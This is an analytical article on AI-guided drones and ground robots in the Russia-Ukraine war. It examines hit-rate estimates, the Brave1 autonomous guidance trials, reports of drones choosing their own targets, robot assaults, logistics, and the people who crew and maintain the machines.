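When no pilot has marked a target, the drone's software has to examine everything in view, decide which objects are targets and choose among them. The only mistake tracking software makes is losing its target, but software that searches for targets can also overlook a real one or attack something that isn't one.

According to *Smart weapons*, the Avengers software of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in video from drones and fixed cameras, and takes 2.2 seconds for each piece. The ministry doesn't say how often the software marks something harmless as enemy equipment, so the 70% figure isn't enough to judge whether the software could be trusted to choose targets.

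Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which ten are enemy vehicles. If the software detects 70% of the vehicles, it finds seven. If it also mistakes 1% of the other 990 objects for vehicles, it makes about ten false reports, so more than half of its reports are wrong. The reports are still useful to an analyst, who can discard the false ones in seconds. A drone that attacked every object it reported would waste most of its attacks, and might hit civilian cars if any were among the objects. Searching gets harder as targets become rarer, and small assault groups and heavy netting have made targets rarer on this front.

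Ukraine is trying to improve the software with better data. The ministry gives companies access to five million labelled frames of combat video showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and Shaheds. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because the models have to run on cheap chips and need quick retraining when conditions change. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's video came from cheap analogue cameras. She said that software trained on it could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian.

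### The Brave1 trials

The best test of terminal guidance was in 2026, when Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 tested products from seven companies on the same task. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the ministry's own account, calls it the first large test of automatic guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. Each drone was a multirotor with propellers larger than ten inches that could carry at least two kilograms. It had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock onto it from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then took both hands off the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle by itself. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass.

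Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reported the result on 9 September. Neither account says which company failed, why, or how many attempts the others missed.

If every company made three attempts, the six that passed hit the vehicle 12 to 18 times in total, and the seventh hit it at most once. The overall hit rate was therefore between 57% and 90% (12 to 19 hits in 21 attempts). Passing was also fairly easy, since a drone that hits its target half the time has a 50% chance of at least two hits in three attempts. If all seven products had a true hit rate of 60%, six or more of them would pass about 23% of the time. The result is good evidence that the typical product hits more often than it misses, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a hit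 rate of 65% from one of 90%.

Neither account mentions jamming, decoys, smoke or trees, and both describe a single vehicle. A drone that finds the only armoured vehicle on a test range has shown that it can detect and track a target, but it hasn't had to choose between targets. In combat, vehicle crews also try to avoid drones.

The trial nevertheless shows clear progress since 2025. In May of that year, a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that drones struggled to follow moving ones. Distance was a problem because a far-off target fills very few pixels. At 500 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a strip of ground 1,000 metres wide, so if the picture is 640 pixels across, a six-metre vehicle takes up about four of them. Better cameras ease this problem but cost more, and those with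 a narrower view ease it but show the pilot less.

The CSIS paper gave more optimistic figures, which came from officials and manufacturers. It put the average recognition range at one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and at two kilometres in ideal conditions. Those figures may describe larger drones with better cameras. More than a year later, the ministry set its threshold for FPV-sized drones at 500 metres, which suggests that one kilometre was not yet normal for them.

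### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most widely cited estimate of the effect of guidance comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation, including the last stretch to the target, raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, one hit takes an average of five to ten drones without autonomous navigation and about 1.25 to 1.4 with it. This roughly agrees with CSIS's statement that one or two drones can now often do a job that used to take eight or nine. CSIS also says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20% to 70% or 80%, but a rise from 10% would be at least sevenfold.

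Other estimates put the hit rate of manually flown drones higher. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in the summer of 2024 that it had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. At that rate, a hit takes two to three drones, so guidance that raised the rate to 80% would cut the number needed by about half, instead of by 75% or more.

| Estimate | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
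|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with officials and manufacturers |
| Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade, given by the maker |
| GZERO Media | 30–50% | 80% | An official's estimate, and a prediction for guided drones |
| Jajcay | 43% | Not tested | One team's record of its own flights, 2024–2025 |
| Brave1 trial | Not tested | 57–90% | Seven companies on a test range |

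None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, in which the same crews fly guided and unguided drones against similar targets. The 80% in the third row is what the official hoped the new drones would achieve. Azhnyuk sells the product his figures describe, and a brigade that gets new equipment early may also be better than average.

The figures may also measure different things. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, jamming brings down 40 before the pilot can lock onto anything, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit their targets. The hit rate is 75% for the drones that locked on but 45% for all the drones launched. The first rate is a fair measure of the guidance software, and companies selling it have good reason to prefer that number, but a commander ordering drones needs the second.

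Hit rates can depend heavily on how they are defined. Jajcay's team had a hit rate of 43%, which rises to 62% if flights lost to enemy jamming are left out, and to 77% if hits with a failed warhead are also counted. The last figure puts even this disappointed team in the 70–80% range, although guidance does not prevent warhead failures.

Hits by guided drones are harder to confirm. When a drone's link fails before impact, a unit can learn the result only from another drone. Dmytro Vovchuk, chief operating officer of the Ukrainian guidance software company NORDA Dynamics, said in a Reuters report carried by the Christian Science Monitor in November 2024 that heavy jamming around valuable targets made it impossible to confirm every strike visually. The company had by then sold more than 15,000 copies of its software, and Vovchuk could point to three tanks that drones using it had definitely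 destroyed, though the true number was surely higher. A published hit rate that leaves out unconfirmed flights could be too high or too low.

Guidance also helps only if the drone gets close enough to lock on. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2024 that Russia placed many of its jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, so drones often lost contact soon after launch. If guidance takes over for the last 500 metres of a ten-kilometre flight, a pilot still has to fly the first 95% of the route. This may be one reason Ukraine kept buying fibre-optic drones while guidance improved.

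Even a modest improvement in hit rate would justify buying the software. Adding a $70 module to a $350 drone raises the price by a fifth, so the drone costs less per hit if its hit rate rises by more than a fifth, for example from 30% to 37%. All the estimates above are well beyond that point. The software also shortens training. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day, so guidance probably helps inexperienced pilots most. It may have the largest effect in units with many new recruits and a much smaller one in the best crews.

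### The tenfold rise

The ministry said in its account of the Brave1 trial that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026. It didn't give the starting number or say what counts as AI guidance.

Ukraine recorded about 105,800 verified drone strikes of all kinds in January and more than 200,000 in June, according to its Ministry of Defence. If AI-guided strikes grew tenfold while all strikes roughly doubled, the AI-guided share grew about fivefold, so it can't have been more than about 20% in January. Within that limit, AI-guided strikes could now be a small or large share of the total. If there were 1,000 in January, there would now be 10,000 a month, or 5% of all strikes, while 15,000 in January would mean 150,000 now, or about three-quarters.

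In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it made that year. Axe dates the first large-scale use of AI on fixed-wing mid-range drones to 2026, a year after FPV drones. By the summer of 2026 Ukrainian units were using more than 70 AI or computer-vision systems, more than 200 companies made AI drones, and Brave1's online marketplace offered 46 AI products. The ministry wants all drones at the front to have such software. These numbers show that the industry is large, but the number of companies doesn't show how many drones each has sold.

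Changes in recording could also account for part of the increase. Units that get a guidance module may start to label their strikes as AI-guided, and the total could include interceptors that hit other drones, a category that grew quickly during 2026. Still, recording errors would have to be very large to produce a tenfold rise on their own, and the trial, the mid-range campaign and the number of products on sale are all consistent with a real increase.

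### Drones reported to choose for themselves

The most detailed report of drones that select their own targets concerns a group of six Russian drones that a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert observed on 18 May 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, each carried a three-kilogram warhead as far as 80 kilometres and had a good camera, a laser rangefinder and a Jetson, a small computer that Nvidia makes for robots. The drones reportedly navigated by comparing the terrain with stored images, detected and classified targets, then selected one and attacked it without an operator's approval. The description matches a model usually known as the V2U.

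The coloured wings were meant to let the drones recognise each other. If that works, it would partly solve the problem of coordinating drones without radio, since jamming doesn't stop them from seeing each other's wings. But drones in a true swarm also share information and divide up targets, and CSIS found that Ukraine had not got beyond small experiments with this. The reports don't make clear how much of this the Russian drones did.

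Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in the spring of 2025, in test groups of two to six. That was roughly 1% of its daily production of small drones. It is also hard to tell from outside whether the drones could attack without permission. Investigators can examine the camera and computer in a recovered drone, but to answer that question they would have to extract and understand its program, or watch it attack when no one could have been in contact with it.

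Other Russian systems were less independent. The Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025, flies without satellite navigation or a pilot's signal and homes in on a target that an operator has selected. An interviewee told the Kyiv Independent that Russia was also giving its Shahed-type drones systems that made them manoeuvre when an interceptor approached. These systems automate evasion but don't choose targets. In January 2026 Russia put Starlink terminals on fixed-wing drones so that people could steer them far behind the front, which it would have had less need to do if it trusted the drones to find trucks on a highway themselves.

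Ukraine has announced similar capabilities. On 29 May 2025 Fedorov said that Brave1 had tested a "mother drone" in combat. He said it could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find, identify and strike aircraft, air-defence systems and infrastructure by itself. The Institute for the Study of War considered its effectiveness and autonomy unclear at the time. Aircraft on an airfield are easy for such software to recognise because they stand in the open, in known places, and have distinctive shapes. Ukrainian pilots still steered the drones that attacked Russian bombers in Operation Spiderweb on 1 June.

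Only one public report says that Ukrainian drones chose and killed people without human approval. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), it appeared on 10 June 2026 and concerns a test in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that ten drones switched to "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers. The government has not confirmed his account, and officially Ukraine has no such weapons.

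A drone that has cut its link sends back no video of its attack. Somebody must have watched from another aircraft or found the bodies afterwards to know that the ten drones killed soldiers, and Small Wars Journal's article cites neither kind of evidence. Bodies alone would be weak evidence because Chasiv Yar was under constant fire in 2024, and a soldier killed by a self-guided drone looks much like one killed by a piloted drone.

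The story is technically plausible. Azhnyuk, who competes in the same industry, said that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but that mass deployment was a different challenge. A program that could recognise human figures would have been enough if the commander believed that only Russian soldiers were in the area. Kokhanovskyy could gain commercially from being first, but he also had reasons to keep quiet because the test may have been illegal. Some test probably took place, but there is no proof of whether the drones killed anybody or how they chose their targets.

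### From June 2025 to autumn 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and called talk of an immediate revolution premature. The automatic lock-on of Russia's Lancet drone had malfunctioned in late 2023 and early 2024. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". Both armies had put their effort into fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and already worked. The institute expected AI drones to need more time, testing and investment.

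This judgement was out of date on terminal guidance within about a year. In the spring of 2026, according to Axe, mid-range drones with AI targeting began to hit Russian supply convoys continually, and Ukrainian forces used them to attack trucks near occupied Mariupol. By September, six companies' systems could hit a moving vehicle from a distance at which FPV cameras couldn't see it, according to one manufacturer's statement 16 months earlier.

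The part about machines that decide has held up better. The institute used "machine learning" for software that performs one trained task, such as homing, and "AI" for software that selects targets and adapts to the situation. Nearly everything that has spread since is machine learning in this sense. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026), an article by the Ukrainian news agency УНН on drones that fly without GPS, still reported that the technology could not fully replace an operator.

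Reports from October 2026 suggest that the detection step is now changing. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of an American-funded broadcaster, quoted a soldier who described software that detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a box around it before the pilot has noticed it (*Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора*, "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator", 2026). The pilot must still accept the target, but a tired pilot with many boxes on the screen may stop checking them, and the software would then be making the choice in practice. None of the published hit rates or strike counts would show whether this was happening.

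Zelensky has warned the United Nations that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Like the companies, he has an interest in how people see the technology, since Ukraine is asking for money and weapons to stay ahead of Russia. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent she suspected that marketing drove much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, because manufacturers need to set their products apart.

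### Why people still choose most targets

Software can't reliably distinguish Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and small groups of Russian infiltrators hide between Ukrainian positions, sometimes closer to Ukrainian soldiers than to their own. A pilot can ask headquarters whether a friendly patrol is in a particular wood, and Ukrainian crews plan flights with an application in the Delta system that helps them avoid hitting their own side. A drone that has lost its link has only the information it had at launch. To attack safely, it would need an area that contains only enemies, and such areas are hard to define along this front because the two sides' positions are mixed together.

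According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because they spend so much time over Russian towns. A mistake there would kill civilians and could reduce foreign support for Ukraine. The benefit would also be small, because targets such as refineries don't move and a person can choose them weeks in advance.

Both armies use decoy launchers and vehicles to draw fire. CSIS reports that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, and the ministry says its software compares shape, surface and engine heat. Neither gives an error rate. Decoy makers can respond, for example by adding a heater, and the software then needs new pictures to tell the decoy from a real target. CSIS therefore warns that recognition models need constant updates from the battlefield.

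Moving and camouflaged targets remain difficult for these drones, and weather can disrupt their sensors. The Kyiv Independent watched a test in which a V-BAT, a million-dollar American reconnaissance drone, photographed a parked car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone called the D4, which then had to find the car. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it eventually found the car without help from its operators. In combat, a delay that long gives the target time to leave and air defences time to shoot at the drone.

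The small computers on drones limit what their software can do. The most capable AI models run in data centres, and a drone most needs autonomy when it has lost the connection it would use to reach them. A fibre-optic drone could in principle get around this, because its cable carries video to a ground station that could hold a much more powerful computer. That computer could find targets for the drone as far as the cable reaches. None of the reports above describes a drone that works this way, but the aircraft would need no new hardware.

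The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that these duties require human judgement, and that when a machine picks the target, it becomes unclear whether the developer, the manufacturer, the commander or the state is responsible. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years without agreeing on binding rules. Ukraine supports resolutions that emphasise the human role, as do the Western governments it depends on.

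For now, letting software mark the target would also save almost no time, because a pilot who has flown a drone to within 500 metres of a truck needs only a second or two to do it. The gain would be large if no pilot were needed. Azhnyuk has said that full autonomy could multiply the effect of Ukraine's FPV force by a factor of 100, since one soldier could then launch many drones. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and CSIS found broad agreement among its commanders and officials that machines should replace people in direct combat.

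Ukraine's stated policy is to pursue autonomy while leaving the final decision to people. In March 2026 the defence ministry set up an AI centre called A1 to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces. In LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), whose title translates as "The question is not how to reach 100% autonomy", the centre's staff described their approach as keeping a human in the loop. CSIS suggests that the human role could later shift towards higher-level supervision, with people still in control of the system. But a person supervising several machines would have less time to look at each target.

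## What operations without infantry show about the people behind the machines

Ukrainian forces have attacked trenches, taken prisoners and guarded positions without infantry in front. But no unit has yet fought, or kept itself supplied and repaired, without people. Pilots steered the machines in every case where the method of control is known. Whenever machines took ground and the aftermath is known, soldiers came to hold it. The pilots rely on loaders, mechanics, drivers and factory workers, many of whom work within reach of enemy drones.

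### Attacks and defences without infantry

The table lists the main cases. The first five come from Ukrainian accounts and the last from Russian ones.

| Date | Place | What the machines did | Who held the ground afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Near Lyptsi, Kharkiv region | About 30 drones and ground robots attacked a fortified position | Infantry, immediately |
| Summer 2025 | Kharkiv region | Ground robots attacked shelters, and the Russians inside surrendered | Infantry, within 15 minutes |
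| 2025 | Not given | One robot with a machine gun guarded a position for 45 days | The robot, then unclear |
| April 2026 (announced) | Not given | Drones and ground robots took a position, and the Russians surrendered | Unclear |
| March–October 2026 | Around Lyman | Robots went ahead of infantry in Operation Vivaldi | Infantry |
| November 2026 | Near Lyman | 28 armed robots attacked | Russian troops |

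The Lyptsi attack is the best documented of these operations. On 20 December 2024 a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard said on television that "dozens" of machines had attacked without infantry, according to Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) gives a fuller account from interviews with officers who took part. The brigade commander gave them a week to organise the attack, and they rehearsed it three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours ahead.

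About 30 machines attacked. They included ground robots with explosives or machine guns, FPV drones and large multirotors that dropped munitions, while surveillance drones flew overhead. Each machine had its own pilot. The pilots sat in different places and followed the fighting on a shared video feed. The attack took an hour or two. Russian forces tried to hit the attacking machines with several FPV drones and failed. One robot got stuck in the mud, and the unit later retrieved it. Infantry then moved in, and Ukraine still held the position in February 2025.

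Fewer than 100 soldiers took part in the Lyptsi attack, including planners and supply staff, or about three for each attacking machine. An infantry assault on the same position might have needed fewer people, but using machines meant that almost none of the soldiers had to cross open ground under fire. CSIS found that people had steered the ground robots by remote control, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026).

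Russian soldiers have surrendered to flying drones since 2022. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme, which let a soldier arrange a time by text message and then follow a drone away from the front with his hands up. In the summer of 2025, soldiers also surrendered to ground robots. Mykola Zinkevych commands NC13, a unit of armed ground robots that began in Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade. He told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that his robots set out to destroy Russian shelters before an infantry attack, but the Russians surrendered and the infantry took the position within 15 minutes without firing a shot. Ukrainian media reported another surrender to an armed robot in January 2026.

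Accepting a surrender also takes people. A robot can persuade a soldier to leave his trench, but it can't take him into custody. Somebody has to see that he is giving up, stop the attack and direct him to troops who can search and guard him.

NC13 also claims that one robot held a position for 45 days in 2025. Zinkevych repeated the claim to Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. The robot carried a machine gun and reportedly needed a recharge every two days. At that rate it needed about 22 recharges, each of which required a crew and probably took it away from its post for a while. On similar robotic turrets, software marks possible targets within 800 metres and a person decides whether to fire, according to Frontliner's *AI soldier*.

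How much the 45 days prove depends on how often the Russians attacked, which is unclear. A machine gun can keep small groups of infiltrators from crossing a field, which is much of what holding a position means on a thinly manned front. But a robot that stays in one place is an easy target for an FPV drone once the enemy finds it. This one probably lasted so long because it was well hidden or in a quiet sector. It also couldn't do other infantry tasks, such as searching a cellar or repairing a trench.

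### The position taken in April 2026

On 13 April 2026 Zelensky said that unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, without infantry or Ukrainian losses. He gave no location, date or scale. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst and former security service officer, thought it was probably a small, secondary position, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026). Other experts told the newspaper that the announcement was mainly publicity. Zelensky was speaking to workers in the arms industry, which wants foreign customers.

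Outsiders have been unable to match the claim to a known operation. 404 Media suggested it was a Khartiia Brigade attack north of Kharkiv that closely resembles the one at Lyptsi. But the Wall Street Journal's report on that attack mentioned no surrender, and a brigade spokesman told the newspaper that the soldiers who went in to secure the position found Russian bodies. The Decoder reported that seven models of ground robot took part in the April operation. That would be a lot for one small position, so Zelensky may have been listing the models in service.

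The claim to be first is also odd, because Ukraine had already announced the Lyptsi attack and the summer 2025 surrender. One possible difference is that infantry followed close behind the machines in both earlier cases but not in the new one. It is unknown whether soldiers occupied the position later.

Fedorov, who was defence minister when Zelensky made the claim, launched a project called the Army of Robots in September. One of its goals is to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). He may have a larger position in mind, or one that the machines also hold afterwards, but he evidently doesn't think the April operation met that goal.

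### Operation Vivaldi and the attack by 28 robots

Ukraine's Third Army Corps made the largest use of ground robots in an offensive during Operation Vivaldi, fought around Lyman between March and October 2026. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes robots breaking into Russian lines and disrupting the defence so that infantry could follow. In July a heavy bomber drone carried a small ground robot into action, and one Ukrainian battalion commander described a drone landing a robot with explosives behind Russian positions. Other ground robots carried machine guns or grenade launchers.

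The corps says it regained 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026). Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, puts the area at about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres). The figures may differ because of how ground that neither side fully controlled was counted. Even the larger figure is only about 0.2% of the territory Russia holds.

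Robots contributed to this result alongside other forces, in what Axe calls "classic combined arms". For months before the ground attack, Ukraine's air force used piloted aircraft to strike behind Russian lines. Many of the drones and robots also relied on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes summarises. The operation therefore depended on a private company, which had blocked Russian users of its civilian service in February. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that the result was a local success and not a decisive change in the war.

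In early November, Russian Telegram channels reported an attack near Lyman that was a much purer test of operating without infantry. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, they counted 28 Ukrainian ground robots, of which two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight were full of explosives. The Russians said they had repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported that Russian drones had won, but argued that the loss would matter little because Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

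The anti-tank launchers were AT-4s, which fire once, so the 18 robots had 36 shots between them and nobody alongside to reload. The Hoover Institution gives a typical price of $24,000 per robot. At that price, 28 robots would cost about $670,000, though armed models may cost more. Ukraine can afford to lose that many and try again. The only known failure of a large robot attack became public through the enemy, so there may have been other failures that neither side published.

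### What ground robots do most of the time

Attacks are a tiny part of the robots' work. In his April speech, Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. The Delta system's later figures for January to March add up to 24,543. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August, totaling 111,377 over the eight months.

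Syrskyi said that robots carried out 50% more missions in March than in February, but the Delta figures show a rise of 14%. He may have been counting something else. Zelensky said that the 22,000 missions had saved lives 22,000 times, which would be true only if a soldier doing the same job would have died every time.

*Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) describes all of these missions as supply and evacuation, while UNITED24 Media says that most were. Neither source gives separate figures for supply and evacuation. The robots bring ammunition, food, water and equipment to the front and take wounded soldiers back. They also evacuate civilians from contested ground, according to *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (Livingstone, 2026).

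Combat missions are much rarer. Ukraine had carried out dozens of robot assaults by September, according to UNITED24 Media. NC13 alone reported more than 60 assault and special operations, 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines and more than 400 strikes in nine months. These total about 560 if none overlap, or 0.5% of the missions in the Delta count. Even if nine other units had each done as much, combat would make up only about 5%.

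NC13 also claims to have saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych told Tucha that this is the number of people the robots replaced. He said that destroying a dugout and the soldiers in it takes up to eight people, and that his unit sent two explosive robots instead. Even if each of the 560 operations and strikes had replaced eight people, the total would be about 4,500, so 6,000 looks too high unless it covers a longer period or some operations replaced much larger groups.

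### Robot losses

Robots now last for far fewer missions in the most dangerous sectors. A robot commander in the Khartiia unit estimated that his machines used to complete 12 to 15 missions each but now last only three or four near Kupiansk, because of FPV drones and mines (Mukhina, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, August 2026). At $24,000 a robot, the vehicle cost per mission rises from about $1,600–2,000 to $6,000–8,000.

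If robots lasted three or four missions everywhere, as they do in the Kupiansk sector, August's 25,143 missions would have used up between 6,300 and 8,400 of them. At the older rate of 12 to 15 missions per robot, the total would be between 1,700 and 2,100. The true number is probably somewhere between, since Kupiansk is one of the harder sectors. Zelensky has told Ukraine's arms industry to deliver at least 50,000 robots. At the Kupiansk loss rate and August's level of use, 50,000 would last six to eight months.

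Russian losses are harder to establish. Ukraine said in November that it had hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that this was forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply. But Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that Ukraine's General Staff had counted 3,213 for the whole war since 2022. Some of the 4,000 hits may have damaged a robot without destroying it, or struck the same robot twice.

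### Replacing a third of the infantry

Ukraine hopes that robots can make up for its shortage of soldiers. In February, many front-line units had 50 to 60% of the soldiers they were supposed to have, and some had 30%. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters held five to ten kilometres of front, according to Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (2026).

In June, 24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026) reported that the Third Army Corps planned to replace 30% of its front-line fighters with robots by autumn, based on an interview with the corps' deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin. A month later ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026), summarising a Forbes article, reported a looser goal for the whole army, in which robots could eventually take over up to a third of the infantry's functions at the front. This goal is easier to meet, because robots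 can take over some of an infantryman's tasks, such as carrying water, without replacing him in the trench.

The best measure of progress is a November estimate by Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander in the corps, that ground robots were handling about 80% of its front-line logistics. At that share, they would have replaced 30% of its fighters only if supply and evacuation had previously occupied about 38% of them. That's possible on a front where soldiers walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions, but nobody has shown it. Zhorin also said that the corps' brigades were short of soldiers, so many of the robots probably filled vacancies rather than freeing soldiers for other work.

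Zinkevych thinks ground robots could eventually take over up to 80% of an infantryman's tasks. He also told Liuksikov that robots do "not replace people", because people have to operate, maintain and improve them. He was talking about moving soldiers out of danger, which doesn't reduce the number the army needs.

### Crews, workshops and training

A drone over the front usually has a crew of several people. In late 2025 reporters from Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, spent two weeks with units in the Donbas for *Killzone Donbas*. They watched a crew of four fly the HF-1, a plywood attack drone with a range of up to 50 kilometres. One man commanded and steered, another navigated, and two prepared the aircraft and launched it from a catapult. At another position, six people operated two heavy bomber drones, with one pilot and two ground crew for each.

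| Unit or task | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi attack | Fewer than 100, including planners and support staff | About 30 attacking machines |
| HF-1 crew | 4 | One drone at a time |
| Heavy bomber crews | 6 | Two drones |
| Gun truck that shoots down drones | 3 | None |

These cases involve roughly three or four people per machine, counting only the drones in the air at one moment. A crew flies many drones in a shift, so the number of people per drone used is much lower. Ukrinform's *Andrii ‘Old Man’ Mishchenko, CODE 9.2 Assault Battalion Commander* describes a heavy-bomber company with 12 crews that can lose seven or eight bombers a day during intense fighting. With three people per crew, the company would have 36 people in its flight crews, plus mechanics and drivers.

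The mechanics matter because new drones often arrive with problems. A soldier called Moderator runs a workshop for fibre-optic drones in a battalion that Suspilne visited. He checks the wiring, prepares the fuses and uses a microscope to show crews how a dirty connector can cut off the video. Pilots call him at five in the morning when a drone won't fly. Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) describes another unit's workshop, crowded with technicians and soldiers, where one man built and repaired the unit's large night bombers. Ground robots also come back from missions damaged, and Suspilne's reporters saw mechanics repairing several that FPV drones had hit.

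Dozens of manufacturers make ground robots with different batteries, motors and wheels, a mix that Zinkevych calls a "zoo" and that makes repairs harder. He also said that a robot from the state's supply system took four to eight months to get from the manufacturer to a combat unit, while needs at the front changed every two months. His unit asks manufacturers for more range and speed than it needs so that a robot isn't out of date when it arrives.

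Robot operators also take time to train. NC13's course lasts six weeks, and other brigades send soldiers to it. Zinkevych said that machine gunners are hard to train and remote machine gunners are harder, because they must learn both the weapon and its control software. He added that training took longer than in 2022 and 2023, and that there was a problem with motivated people.

The total number of soldiers in unmanned units is uncertain. Brovdi has said that the Unmanned Systems Forces make up about 2% of Ukraine's military personnel. That figure excludes the drone and robot units in ordinary brigades, so the real share must be a good deal higher. The Third Assault Brigade, for example, had a robot platoon in each battalion and two robot companies by late 2025.

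### Software that drives the robots

Software may reduce the number of drivers that ground robots need. In November 2026, the Argos company of Ukraine's National Guard described a ground robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering (Mukhina 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The soldiers had scanned the route beforehand and built the map that the software followed. During the drive, the crew watched for mines and Russian drones.

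A few days later the robot manufacturer Tencore announced that its software had driven ground robots of the Achilles brigade along a front-line route for 17 hours, which it called a world first. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports that in November the company had said an earlier combat mission, in the summer, was only "maybe" the first. Without the software, a unit would need two or three drivers taking turns over 17 hours. One person could perhaps watch several such robots at once, although neither report describes that. A robot that leaves its mapped route or reaches a new crater in the road may still need a person to take over.

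### Attacks on drone crews

Both armies try to kill the people who operate the other side's drones. Russia's Rubicon formation makes crews one of its main targets, and Ukraine's points system has awarded more points for killing a drone operator than for killing an infantryman. A trained pilot takes weeks to replace, and killing a crew grounds its drones.

When Suspilne visited the workshop in late 2025, a Russian fibre-optic drone was on the table. Russian forces had tried to hit one of the battalion's FPV crews with it.

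Crews are also in danger on the way to their positions. They leave almost a day before their shift begins, drive as far as they safely can and load their equipment onto a small ground robot. Then they walk the last 5 to 12 kilometres, which takes from a few hours to three days because they have to hide whenever drones are overhead. The battalion lost 14 vehicles to drone strikes around Pokrovsk in a short period. Its commander said a position also needs a generator, batteries and a satellite terminal, more than a single pickup can carry.

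Soldiers there said Rubicon arrived around August 2025 and concentrated on cutting the roads. One pilot said the Russians could send 200 FPV drones a day against a single line of trees to control a road. Rubicon can therefore stop a crew without finding it, by keeping batteries and drones from reaching it.

Remote control has moved drone pilots out of danger faster than it has moved the loaders, drivers and mechanics who work with them. The Nemesis, a heavy drone, uses a satellite link, so its pilot can work far from the front, but two soldiers still have to attach the cargo and change the batteries near the launch site. On the night the reporters were there, the crew's pickup got stuck in the mud, then broke down for good after it had left the most dangerous ten kilometres. Another vehicle had to tow it.

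### Factories and imported parts

Many of Ukraine's drones come from small workshops that depend on manual work. NPR's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes one in a Kyiv basement, managed by a 31-year-old former barista. Volunteers can learn to build drones from online courses, which makes it easy to find new workers. Production is hard for Russia to destroy because there is no single large factory to bomb.

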